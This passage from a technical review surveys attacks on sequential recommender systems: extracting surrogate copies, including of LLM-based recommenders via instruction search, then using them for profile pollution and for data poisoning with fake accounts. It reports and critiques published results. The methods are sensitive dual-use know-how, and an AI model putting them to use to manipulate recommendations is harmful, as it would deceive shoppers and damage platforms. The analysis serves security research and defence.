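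With 10% of the data and 5,000 histories, Agreement@10 on Beauty was 0.651 for NARM, compared with 0.410 for autoregressive histories, and 0.520 for BERT4Rec, compared with 0.285. SASRec hardly changed, at 0.371 compared with 0.361. The gains on MovieLens-1M and Steam ranged from 0.004 to 0.071. Most of the benefit came from very little data. With 1% of it, about 3,500 of Beauty's recorded interactions, NARM still reached 0.618.

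The real data probably helps more by showing how often users choose from the catalogue instead of the list than by showing which items they pick. Zhang and Liu score both components on a measure labelled "Auc", which normally means that 0.5 is chance. The sampler scored only 0.53 to 0.67. The component that decides whether a user picks from the list or the catalogue scored 0.70 to 0.81 on Beauty, where the method helped most, but 0.51 to 0.57 on Steam.

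Zhang and Liu also added a loss term for items that the surrogate ranks too high or too low. With ordinary autoregressive histories, this term raised agreement by 0.016 or less in eight of nine cases. They set aside how the copyist gets the data, but mention unauthorised database access as one way, which the law would treat very differently from collecting public reviews.

### Changing the surrogate or the loss

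A copyist can also keep the queries simple and learn more from the answers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the Sim4Rec one) presented a graph-based attack that uses a generator to invent interactions but focuses mainly on the surrogate. They compared surrogate architectures and found that graph convolution worked best. A graph convolution model treats each user and item as a point in a network and computes that point's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors. Wang and colleagues designed their version to avoid overfitting, which here means learning peculiarities of the invented data that don't apply to the target. Their 17.4% gain over an attack that uses real data was on LightGCN, which is itself a graph convolution model, so some of the gain may come from the surrogate's similarity to the target.

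Zhang and colleagues kept autoregressive histories and added their position-weighted term to the 2021 loss. The item in position $j$ of the target's list gets a value of $0.97^{\,j-1}$, which the software converts into a share of attention, and the surrogate learns to match these shares as well as the order. They illustrate this with a list of three items that receive shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the shares fall much more slowly under the actual settings. On a list of 100, the top item gets only about 1.6 times the share of the tenth and 6.7 times the share of the last.

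The gains were mostly small on MovieLens-1M and larger on Steam. The table compares Agreement@10 under three losses: the 2021 loss, one that Zhang and colleagues took from work on membership inference, and their own.

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.747 / 0.724 / 0.757 | 0.722 / 0.752 / 0.763 | 0.381 / 0.369 / 0.468 |
| SASRec | 0.662 / 0.711 / 0.724 | 0.702 / 0.767 / 0.782 | 0.423 / 0.424 / 0.433 |
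| BERT4Rec | 0.581 / 0.569 / 0.631 | 0.607 / 0.695 / 0.721 | 0.342 / 0.345 / 0.362 |

The new loss is best in all nine cells. Its results are on average about 0.05 higher than the 2021 figure, but only 0.03 higher than the better of the two older losses. The attention shares are a guess about human readers, and the target's scores may decrease quite differently down the list.

### How far to trust the gains

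Many of these improvements are smaller than the differences between papers that test the same method. When Zhou and colleagues ran the 2021 attack for their watermarking study, they got an Agreement@10 of 0.424 for SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where Yue and colleagues had got 0.662. For BERT4Rec, they got 0.498 where Yue and colleagues had got 0.593. Different budgets or training settings might explain this, but a gain of 0.03 in one paper could easily disappear in another. The papers on Sim4Rec, LLM4MEA and the position-weighted loss each compare their method with the 2021 one but not with each other's, so these figures don't show which is best.

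Better queries may also matter less as the query budget grows. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a simpler system, which makes predictions with a linear model and then chooses the best way to allocate resources. In tests on synthetic data, one attack sent uniformly random queries, another looked for points where the system's decision changes, and a third mixed the two. All three had almost no prediction error after 3,000 queries. On Beauty, Sim4Rec was still ahead of the other methods at 5,000 histories, so recommenders with large catalogues seem harder to copy.

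Copies with similar agreement scores may also differ in ways those scores don't measure. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) examined sets of surrogates that matched a target almost equally well on tabular data, medical images and text. The surrogates still varied widely in other respects, such as how fairly they treated different groups. If this holds for recommenders, two copies with an Agreement@10 of 0.75 might respond quite differently to a manipulated history, and neither Sim4Rec's penalties nor a simulated shopper would reveal the difference.

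### Copying recommenders built on language models

In some newer recommenders, the model being copied is a language model. The platform turns a user's history into text, adds an instruction and asks the fine-tuned model to name the next item. The instruction affects the answers, but outsiders cannot see it.

In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) copy such a target in two steps. Their copyist has 20% of the real interactions, perhaps from public reviews, and can send a limited number of queries. First, a program uses GPT-4o to generate instructions from examples of real histories and the item that came next in each, looking for instructions that might have produced those next items. The program scores each instruction, combines the best two, rewords others at random and repeats this until the top score stops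 rising. It then trains the surrogate with the winning instruction, using the real histories and versions altered by swapping items, deleting items or cutting out part of the sequence. The target supplies the answers for the altered histories. The surrogate is a Llama model with about one billion parameters, and the target has three billion.

This copyist is stronger than the one in Sim4Rec, who has no real data. One weakness is that the search scores each instruction by how well the surrogate predicts what real people chose next, and an instruction that scores well may be quite unlike the one the owner wrote. The surrogate learns the target's behaviour, including its mistakes, only from the answers to the altered histories.

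## Changing one user's recommendations

An attacker who has trained a surrogate can use it to plan an attack on the target model. The simplest kind, profile pollution, affects one user at a time. The attacker adds items to a user's history so that the recommender shows that user something the attacker wants to promote. This works without retraining the target model or changing its parameters.

The surrogate helps because it tends to rank items as the target does. The attacker can experiment freely on the surrogate and see every score. Suppose the attacker finds that two city-building games in a player's history move strategy games up the surrogate's list. The same two games should then move strategy games up the target's list too.

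### Why an attack on the copy can work on the original

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for an idealised pair of models that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. One model converts an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed row of weights. The other uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two matrices cancel out, so the outputs are equal:

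$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

An attacker who changes the input changes both outputs by exactly the same amount, but adding $\delta$ to the internal vector changes one model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the other's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which can be very different. With a random rotation and an internal vector of 64 numbers, the best attack on one model has on average about a tenth of its effect on the other, and half the time it moves the output in the wrong direction.

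Gupta and colleagues found much the same with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Images altered to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often or slightly less often, but altered internal vectors rarely fooled the others.

A surrogate recommender's item vectors may look nothing like the target's, even when the two models produce similar lists, so changing a vector in the surrogate is useless against the target. A game added to a user's history, however, is the same input to both models.

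Real surrogates only approximate their targets, so an attack loses some of its force on the way. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimate how much. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the target model, meaning the direction of change in the input that helps the attacker most, and let $\hat{g}$ be the same thing on the surrogate. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$, an attacker with white-box access to the target moves along $g$ and gains $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along $\hat{g}$ and gains $\varepsilon\,(\hat{g}\cdot g)/\lVert\hat{g}\rVert$. The share of the effect that survives is

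$$\frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\lVert\hat{g}\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If $g$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{g}$ is (1, 0), the white-box attacker gains $5\varepsilon$ and the other gains $3\varepsilon$, or 60% as much. If the gradients are at right angles, the transferred attack does nothing, and at wider angles it backfires.

Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences. One is how strongly the target reacts to small changes in its input, because a very sensitive target's output is easy to change even with a mediocre surrogate. The other is how stable the surrogate is. If training it on slightly different data would produce a very different model, the attacker may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Their experiments confirmed all this for classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces.

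The formula is only a rough guide for recommenders, because adding a whole item to a history is not a small change and the attacker can choose only from items that exist. Agreement@10 also doesn't measure the angle.

### Choosing which items to add

In their 2021 paper, Yue and colleagues define the attack as a search. Let $x$ be the user's history, $f_b$ the target model and $E_t$ a measure of how prominently a list shows the promoted item $t$. The attacker wants the added items $z$ that make $t$ as prominent as possible:

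$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\,E_t\big(f_b([x;z])\big)$$

Here $[x;z]$ is the history with the new items appended. The attacker would need a great many queries to work this out on a black box, so they run the search on the surrogate.

The program chooses one item at a time. It puts the promoted item at the end of the history as a placeholder, then calculates a loss that is low when the surrogate predicts the promoted item as the user's next choice. The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which each number in the placeholder's vector should change to make that prediction more likely. The program moves every number by a fixed step in its direction, a technique that researchers first used against image classifiers.

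The resulting vector usually doesn't match any real item, so the program finds the ten items whose vectors are closest to it in direction. It tries each one in the placeholder's position, keeps the one that gives the promoted item the highest score on the surrogate, and moves on to the next position. The promoted item may be one of the additions, but not twice in a row, because a history that only repeated it would be a trivial solution.

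The gradient lets the program try only ten products at each position, instead of all 54,542 in the Beauty catalogue.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* that this kind of search relies on a single gradient step, which is too crude to find the best item. They add that the ideal item may not exist, and the nearest real one may have a different effect. Trying ten candidates on the surrogate partly answers the second criticism, because the program then chooses an item by its measured effect and not just its position. It can still miss a better item outside the ten.

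Du and colleagues propose an alternative that tests every item in the catalogue and estimates how the recommender would change if its owner retrained it on the altered histories. It requires the model's parameters and the original training data. "Profile pollution" therefore means something different in their paper, because the attack works through retraining. The same is true of *Potent but Stealthy* (2025), which replaces a few items in some of the training histories. It assumes the attacker either knows the model's design or has already extracted a surrogate. Extraction has become a starting assumption in this literature, although the quality of the surrogate varies a good deal between datasets.

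A follow-up from some of the 2021 team has similar limits. In *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) replace items already in the history instead of adding new ones, using the size of the gradient at each position to find the items that most influence the list. They gave the attacker the model's weights to study the attack separately from extraction, so their results do not show how well it transfers.

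### How far the promoted items rose

In 2021, Yue and colleagues tested whether attacks developed on their surrogates, which they had trained on 5,000 invented histories, also worked on the target model. They added ten items to each MovieLens-1M history and two to each Steam and Beauty history, then sent the altered histories to the target model and recorded where the promoted item ranked. Steam and Beauty histories are much shorter on average, so the two added items made up a larger share of them than the ten did of the MovieLens-1M histories.

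They compared their gradient method with three others. One alternated the promoted item with random items and needed no surrogate. Another used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the promoted item's rank. The third alternated the promoted item with items that have similar vectors in the surrogate. The gradient method beat all three on every dataset. On Steam, it raised the promoted items' average NDCG@10 from 0.070 to 0.381.

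An item that always came fifth would score 0.387, and one in a random position would score about 0.045, so the rise to 0.381 is large. But this test again ranks the item against only 100 random others, so the result doesn't mean that users would see the promoted games on a list of ten.

Yue and colleagues also planned the same attack using the target model itself, to measure how much an attacker loses by working from a surrogate. The last column below shows how much of this attack's effect was achieved by the one planned on the surrogate when the target was NARM.

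| Dataset | Items added | Surrogate's Agreement@10 | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 10 | 0.747 | 94.8% |
| Steam | 2 | 0.722 | 66.2% |
| Beauty | 2 | 0.425 | 55.6% |

The surrogates for MovieLens-1M and Steam agreed with their targets almost equally well, yet the attack lost about 5% of its effect on MovieLens-1M and a third on Steam. This is partly because the MovieLens-1M result was already close to the maximum. With ten added films, the promoted items reached an average NDCG@10 of about 0.88 out of a possible 1, so the attack could hardly have kept less than 88% of its effect. Ten additions may also make up for a few poor choices, which two cannot. The Steam and Beauty figures are probably a better guide to how useful a surrogate is when the attacker can add only a few items.

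Popularity also made a large difference. Yue and colleagues split the catalogue into the most popular 20% of items, the least popular 20% and the 60% in between. The table shows the promoted items' NDCG@10 before and after the attack.

| Promoted items | Target | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | NARM | 0.202 → 0.987 | 0.313 → 0.850 | 0.261 → 0.650 |
| | SASRec | 0.217 → 0.981 | 0.327 → 0.745 | 0.246 → 0.825 |
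| | BERT4Rec | 0.201 → 0.968 | 0.311 → 0.714 | 0.260 → 0.521 |
| In between | NARM | 0.037 → 0.902 | 0.012 → 0.341 | 0.023 → 0.106 |
| | SASRec | 0.034 → 0.876 | 0.012 → 0.585 | 0.030 → 0.556 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.036 → 0.901 | 0.009 → 0.152 | 0.027 → 0.105 |
| Least popular | NARM | 0.005 → 0.701 | 0.000 → 0.017 | 0.002 → 0.001 |
| | SASRec | 0.008 → 0.760 | 0.000 → 0.160 | 0.009 → 0.557 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.009 → 0.760 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.010 |

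On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised even obscure films close to the top. On the sparser datasets, the least popular items barely rose with NARM and BERT4Rec. This makes the attack less useful, because sellers of unknown products have the most reason to cheat. The surrogate may be part of the problem, since autoregressive histories contain few unpopular items and so give it little data from which to learn how the target ranks them.

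SASRec is the exception. The score for its least popular Beauty products rose from 0.009 to 0.557. Its average score across Steam and Beauty rose from 0.071 to 0.571, while NARM's rose from 0.068 to 0.286. This is probably because SASRec reacts strongly to the last few items in a history, which fits Demontis and colleagues' point about sensitive targets. The quality of the copy is a less likely explanation, because the SASRec surrogate was not an especially good copy and, on Beauty, matched its target less closely than the NARM surrogate did. An owner who wants to know how exposed a recommender is would learn more by testing how it reacts to added items than by estimating how closely somebody could copy it.

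### Adding records of what people choose together

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper added the position-weighted loss, also changed how the program chooses items. They object that a gradient may pick items that have nothing to do with the promoted one. In their example, the gradient method adds a smart speaker to promote running headphones. Their program therefore scores each candidate $j$ on two things:

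$$S(j)=w_g\,\mathrm{sim}_g(j)+w_s\,\tilde{s}(j\mid t)$$

The term $\mathrm{sim}_g(j)$ measures how well the item's vector matches the gradient's direction, as in the 2021 method. The term $\tilde{s}(j\mid t)$ measures how often people have viewed or bought item $j$ together with the promoted item $t$. The two weights add up to 1. The program tries the best candidates on the surrogate, as before.

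They report that on MovieLens-1M the promoted items' hit rate was about 2.4% higher with the surrogate-based attack than with the best earlier method. They also report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 "in black-box scenarios".

That range is probably what an attacker could achieve with full access to the target, rather than the success of an attack planned on a surrogate and carried out on a black box. In the 2021 paper, which Zhang and colleagues follow closely, the "black-box" version of the attack is the one planned on the target model itself. The 2026 paper also uses "BlackBox" in its results for the target model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on MovieLens-1M, they reported figures between about 0.82 and 0.90, all below 0.93. These lower figures are probably what a surrogate makes possible. Zhang and colleagues don't define "success", but it is presumably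 Recall or NDCG, since their only other stated measure is agreement.

A gain of 2.4% is also small for this field, where two teams' results from the same extraction method can differ by much more.

The records of joint views and purchases raise a different problem, because Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker has no training data but compute $\tilde{s}$ "from historical logs". A platform's logs of who viewed and bought what are its training data, or very close to it. An outsider might get a rough substitute from public reviews or from the "customers also bought" lists that some shops display. The paper also mentions closeness of category as a possible measure, and anyone who can browse the catalogue can see categories. But it doesn't explain where the logs in the experiments came from. If they were the MovieLens histories, the attacker in these tests was not data-free.

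This may matter little for the strength of the attack. With BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, adding the log-based term alone raised success from 0.817 to 0.8187, while the new extraction loss alone raised it to 0.837. Most of the gain seems to come from the better surrogate. The log-based term is meant to make the additions resemble normal behaviour, and the main evidence that it does is a comparison of two sets of added films for a single MovieLens user. An attacker without logs could probably drop the term and promote items almost as well.

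### Access to the history

An attacker can use a surrogate to work out which items to add to a user's history, but adding them requires write access to that history, which querying the recommender doesn't provide. The 2021 algorithm also starts from the user's existing history, so the attacker has to know or guess what is in it.

Yue and colleagues say they assume that the attacker can both read the profile and add to it, and they leave it to other security researchers to work out how. The 2022 follow-up also treats profile pollution as requiring a security breach. All the success rates above therefore apply only once an attacker has got into the history, and they don't measure how often that occurs.

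The requirement also limits the attack's scale. Each polluted history affects one person, so an attacker needs access to 10,000 histories to reach 10,000 shoppers. Attackers can change their own histories without a breach, but this affects only their own recommendations.

Someone with write access may not need a surrogate. Its value is how much better well-planned additions work than crude ones. The 2021 comparison with random alternation measures that advantage offline, but the best evidence that crude methods work on real services comes from an earlier study.

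### Pollution on real sites

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tested pollution on YouTube, Google search and Amazon without building a surrogate. They worked out roughly how each service used a person's history, partly from published descriptions and partly by watching what it recommended. They then chose videos, search terms or products that should make the service show the content they wanted to promote. A surrogate could have replaced this planning, but the rest of the attack would have been the same.

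| Service | What they tried to promote | Success |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | 100 popular channels | All 100 |
| YouTube, volunteers' accounts | One moderately popular channel | 14 of 22 people |
| Google, short-term effect | 846 pages already among the first ten results | 371 rose (44%) |
| Google, lasting effect | 4,959 pages already among the first ten results | 851 rose (17%) |
| Amazon, new accounts | 3,200 best-selling products | About 78% |

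An existing watch history can partly protect a YouTube user. On new accounts, the promoted videos took both of the personalised places beside all 114 test videos. On the volunteers' accounts, Xing and colleagues counted a success when at least one promoted video appeared during each of three viewings, and the attack succeeded for 64% of people. Among the ten volunteers who shared their watch histories, the attack tended to work less well on those with longer histories, although it succeeded nearly 80% of the time on one account with almost 3,500 viewings.

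Attacks on Google search show a similar difference between quick and lasting effects, though they change search results rather than recommendations. The short-term attack relied on recent searches and wore off after about four more searches or ten minutes. It moved 28% of results from the second and third pages to the first, while the lasting attack moved less than 1%. When Xing and colleagues repeated their successful attacks on the accounts of ten volunteers with long search histories, 97% of the short-term attacks and 78% of the lasting ones still worked.

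On Amazon, as in the 2021 experiment, the attack was less effective for less popular products. Xing and colleagues attributed this to Amazon's system having few links between rarely bought products and others. Products in the top 2,000 of their category had at least a 50% chance of promotion through viewed items. Gift cards were the hardest category to promote, at about 5%, apparently because Amazon preferred to recommend its own gift cards.

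These tests are old, and Xing and colleagues call their attacks fragile because each service could block them fairly easily. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) later tried again on other sites in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, using only accounts they had created themselves. On YouTube, pollution still worked on nine accounts, and it worked much better on the five whose viewing history they had cleared beforehand. On Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, they tried to promote 50 products in the "You may like" part of the home page and checked the page 100 times, but none appeared. They concluded that Taobao used that space for products it wanted to promote itself.

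Neither study used a copied recommender, so they don't show how much a surrogate would have helped. It could have added little where simple methods already worked, as with best-sellers on Amazon. It might have helped most with obscure products, but those were also the hardest to promote in the 2021 experiment on sparse data.

The live services also followed rules that the offline experiments leave out. In 2013, YouTube did not recommend videos that the user had already watched. The 2021 algorithm may add the promoted item to the user's history, and the experiment still counts it as a success if the target model ranks that item highly. Under YouTube's rule, adding the promoted item to the history would have kept it from being recommended.

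## Poisoning the training data with fake users

In data poisoning, the attacker opens accounts, gives them invented histories and waits for the platform to retrain its recommender on data that includes them. If the attack succeeds, the retrained model recommends the promoted item to people whose accounts the attacker never touched. Profile pollution, by contrast, affects one person at a time and requires write access to that person's history.

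Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, consider adding fake users more practical than changing real users' histories, because anyone can open an account but changing other people's histories means hacking into their accounts. However, the attacker sees no result until the next retraining, and the platform may delete the fake accounts before then.

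Yue and colleagues define poisoning as another search. With $X$ for the real histories and $Z$ for the fake ones, the attacker wants

$$Z^{*}=\arg\max_{Z}\sum_{x\in X}E_t\big(f'_b(x)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad f'_b=\arg\min_{f}L_{rec}(f,\;Z\cup X)$$

Here $L_{rec}$ is the loss the platform minimises in training, $f'_b$ is the retrained target model, and $E_t$ again measures how prominently a list shows the promoted item $t$. An attacker cannot solve this directly, because testing each set of fake users would mean retraining the platform's model. The surrogate helps the attacker guess which fake users would work.

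### Unlikely companions

In the 2021 attack, each fake history alternates between the promoted item and other items. If many users choose two items together, a recommender learns to suggest one after a user chooses the other. Earlier attacks had used this pattern, and Yue and colleagues added a way to choose the items that alternate with the promoted one.

The program starts a history with the promoted item and adds a random item as a placeholder. As in profile pollution, it uses the surrogate's gradient to adjust the placeholder's vector in the promoted item's favour, but it then finds the ten real items least similar to the adjusted vector, instead of the most similar. It replaces the placeholder with one of the ten at random and adds the promoted item again. It repeats this until the history is long enough.

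The reasoning is that the model learns little from a fake history in which the promoted item follows one that already leads to it. A seller promoting a strategy game would therefore place it after something like a fishing simulator, which creates a new link, rather than after another strategy game. After enough of these fake histories, the model should learn to suggest the strategy game whatever the user chose before.

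A history in which every other item is the same looks suspicious. Yue and colleagues suggest disguising it with items chosen more naturally, but they do not report how much this would weaken the attack.

### The 2021 experiment

Yue and colleagues added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, or 60 on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. They promoted 25 items at once, with the program drawing one at random at each step, to avoid retraining the target model for every item. They then retrained it once and checked where it ranked the 25 items for real users, again against 100 random others.

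On Beauty, the promoted items' average NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240. The table shows the results by popularity on all three datasets, averaged over the NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec targets.

| Promoted items | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.207 → 0.256 | 0.317 → 0.341 | 0.256 → 0.422 |
| In between | 0.036 → 0.056 | 0.011 → 0.020 | 0.027 → 0.220 |
| Least popular | 0.007 → 0.022 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.004 → 0.119 |

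Across the datasets, the score rose by about 31% for the most popular items, by over 300% for moderately popular items and by over 1,000% for the least popular. Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning is especially useful for obscure items. But the least popular items started so close to zero that a twelvefold rise took them only to about 0.048, roughly what an item in a random position would score. Most of the gain also comes from the Beauty dataset. Without it, the rise for moderately popular items drops from about 300% to 64%.

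Part of the reason may be that 1% of users can supply much more than 1% of the data. If the fake histories had 50 items, like the invented histories elsewhere in the study, the 402 fake Beauty users added about 20,000 interactions to 354,000 real ones. Each promoted product would then have gained about 400 appearances, compared with six or seven for the average Beauty product. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack barely worked on Steam, where the same calculation gives each promoted game over 3,000 extra appearances, about ten times the average.

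Poisoning was weaker overall than profile pollution. Yue and colleagues say this is because the poisoning attack promoted 25 items at once, and because a polluter can tailor the added items to a user's known history.

### Does a closer copy make a stronger attack?

Yue and colleagues also planned the poisoning on the target model itself, which is equivalent to having a perfect copy, and it worked about as well as poisoning planned on the surrogate. Profile pollution, by contrast, lost a third of its effect on Steam and almost half on Beauty when planned on the NARM surrogate instead of the target. They suggest that the method of generating fake users, rather than the surrogate's similarity to the target, may limit poisoning. If so, an attacker would gain little from using more queries to make a better copy.

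In the *Sim4Rec* paper, Wang and colleagues found instead that poisoning tended to be stronger when the copy was closer to the target. They made four copies of a SASRec target, one each using random histories, the 2021 autoregressive method, their own method and a method that relies on the target's parameters. They then used each copy to plan poisoning and measured the promoted item's Recall@10 after the attack.

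Wang and colleagues tested two poisoning methods. One uses the same gradient technique as the 2021 attack. The other is LOKI, from *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2020). LOKI uses reinforcement learning to train a program to write fake histories, rewarding it when they promote the chosen item in a simulated recommender. Retraining the simulated recommender after every attempt would take too long, so LOKI uses influence functions, which estimate how an extra training example would change a model.

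LOKI normally trains its own surrogate on real data, but it did about as well with the copy extracted by Sim4Rec, which used no real data. This matters because Yue and colleagues had criticised LOKI for assuming that the attacker holds the complete training data. They had also called it infeasible for recurrent networks and Transformers, because influence functions need second derivatives, which take too much computation for such models. SASRec is a Transformer, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they got round this problem.

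The two studies may have measured different parts of the same curve. Wang and colleagues' four SASRec copies had an Agreement@10 of 0.33 to 0.72 on MovieLens-1M, 0.21 to 0.65 on Steam and 0.04 to 0.24 on Beauty. The worst of these barely match the original, so it is not surprising that better copies helped. Yue and colleagues compared a reasonably close copy with a perfect one, and the benefit of extra closeness may have levelled off by that point. On Beauty, though, their copies had an agreement of only 0.29 to 0.43, so the benefit would have to level off early.

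The 2021 method also makes little use of the surrogate. It picks at random from the ten least suitable companions and never estimates the effect of retraining. A rough copy can probably identify an unsuitable product among 54,542 as well as the original can. LOKI uses the simulated recommender to judge each fake history, so it should lose more effectiveness when that recommender is wrong. But Wang and colleagues also saw an improvement with the gradient technique, so reliance on the surrogate cannot fully explain the disagreement.

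I find the evidence from Sim4Rec suggestive but thin. It covers only cases where the surrogate and target are both SASRec, and the four copies differ in more than how closely they match the target. For instance, Sim4Rec's invented histories contain more unpopular items than autoregressive ones, which might make a surrogate more useful for planning attacks that promote obscure products, regardless of its Agreement@10. Wang and colleagues give the poisoning results only in a chart without printed numbers, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

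A better test, which neither team ran, would use a single extraction method and vary only the query budget, producing copies of one target that range from nearly useless to very close. Researchers would use each copy to plan the same number of fake users for the same promoted items, with several poisoning methods. They would also include the target itself as a perfect copy, and an attack with no surrogate as a baseline. Each case would need several retrainings, because training the same model twice gives slightly different rankings. If the attack's success stopped improving once copies reached a low level of agreement with the target, Yue and colleagues would be right about the bottleneck.

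### Simulating the retraining

Tang and colleagues' work suggests that a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in planning an attack. The surrogate has to predict how the target will change when it trains on the fake users, as well as what it recommends now. Let $L$ be a loss that falls as the promoted item rises in real users' lists, and let $\theta^{*}$ be the surrogate's parameters after training on both real and fake data. The gradient that tells the attacker how to improve the fake data $Z$ has two parts:

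$$\nabla_{Z}L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^{*}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial Z}$$

The right-hand part captures how the fake data changes the trained model, which is the purpose of poisoning. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had ignored it. To calculate it, the attacker's program has to record each step of the surrogate's training and work backwards through them, which takes a lot of memory. To save memory, the program can go back through only the last few steps. In a test on artificial data, going back through 5% of the steps achieved 65% of the full effect.

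Tang and colleagues then tested whether fake users planned on a surrogate also worked against other models. They used Gowalla, a dataset of 13,100 users' visits to 14,000 places, with 131 fake users and five places to promote. Two of the surrogates were weighted matrix factorisation (WRMF) models, which learn a vector for each user and each item. One attack used the fuller gradient, and the other used the older shortcut with a different training procedure. The two surrogates recommended almost equally well, with a Recall@50 of 0.289 and 0.290. But fake users planned with the fuller gradient worked well against all the other models, while those planned with the shortcut did much worse in most cases. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that the poisoning method matters more, at least when the attacker already has the real data, as Tang and colleagues assumed.

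Attacks also worked better when the surrogate and the target had similar designs. Those built with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, were especially effective against a similar target. Most attacks were much less effective against an older type of recommender that compares items directly and learns no vectors.

Tang and colleagues found much the same pattern as the 2021 study, although their description of poisoning as less effective for unpopular items seems to contradict it. When the WRMF model was the target, the share of users who saw at least one promoted place in their top 50 rose from 10.1% to 14.1% for the most popular places, and from 0.05% to 1.8% for the least popular half. The popular places gained more users, but the relative increase was far larger for the unpopular ones.

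### When the surrogate is the wrong type of model

Poisoning attacks seem to work even when the attacker's surrogate differs slightly in design from the target recommender. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) changed the number of layers in a neural recommender so that it no longer matched the surrogate, and the attacks still raised the promoted items notably. But the attacker knew the target's algorithm and had its training data, so the size of the network was the only thing the attacker didn't know.

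Larger differences between the surrogate and the target weaken the attack more. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, ran Tang and colleagues' attack, which they call RevAdv, with a WRMF surrogate on MovieLens-1M. When the target was also WRMF, the share of users with at least one of five promoted films in their top 20 rose from 6.1% to 7.4%. When the target was BPR, another model that learns vectors for users and items, it rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. With LightGCN, a more complex graph-based model, as the surrogate, the attack worked better against a LightGCN target but slightly worse against WRMF and BPR.

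Xie and colleagues argue that these attacks overfit to the surrogate, and their remedy is a method called SharpAP. Before each update of the fake data, it shifts the surrogate's parameters a small distance in the direction that hurts the attack most, and then improves the fake users against this altered model. The reasoning comes from a bound on the attacker's loss on the target model, whose parameters are $\theta^{v}$:

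$$L(\theta^{v})\;\le\;L(\theta^{*})+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta^{*})\rVert+\tfrac{1}{2}M\varepsilon^{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance between the two sets of parameters, and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change. If the loss is steep around the surrogate's parameters, a small difference between the models could ruin the attack, so the attacker should look for fake users that work for all parameters near the surrogate's. With SharpAP, the BPR figure rose to 4.3% and the WRMF figure to 7.8%.

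The bound assumes that the target's parameters are close to the surrogate's. That is doubtful, because models with very different parameters can give the same recommendations, as with the rotated vectors described earlier. SharpAP's gains were fairly consistent across targets, but perhaps for a simpler reason. For example, it may steer the attacker away from fake users that exploit quirks of one surrogate.

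### Surrogates from public pages

Other researchers have built surrogates without any training data, using what websites show to ordinary users. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, describe two ways to collect the recommendations. On a shopping site, their program opens a product page and records the list of related products, such as those under "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". It then opens one of the listed products, chosen at random but with better odds for those near the top, and repeats. On sites that recommend only from a user's own history, the program opens accounts, rates random items and records what the site suggests.

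The resulting surrogate learns a vector for every item rather than producing a list for each user. Products that appear on each other's pages have vectors close together, and higher-ranked ones are closer still. To promote a product, the program calculates how that product's vector would have to move to become a neighbour of many others, then works out which pairs of items fake users should choose together to cause that movement. Each fake user on a shopping site gets a list of 50 items, with ten such pairs and 30 popular items as padding.

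Zhang and colleagues tested the surrogate against five types of recommender trained on MovieLens-1M. They compared the surrogate's similarity scores for pairs of films with the target's. The correlations in their table range from 0.48 to 0.68, though they describe all of them as above 0.5. Despite this moderate match, they report that the attacks worked on nine algorithms and nine datasets, and did better than earlier attacks that used knowledge of both the algorithm and the training data.

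That is further evidence that poisoning may not need a close copy. The earlier attacks may also have made poor use of the information they had, as Tang and colleagues found with the missing part of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues collected recommendations from real websites, but for ethical reasons they ran the attacks only on datasets.

### Attacks with no surrogate

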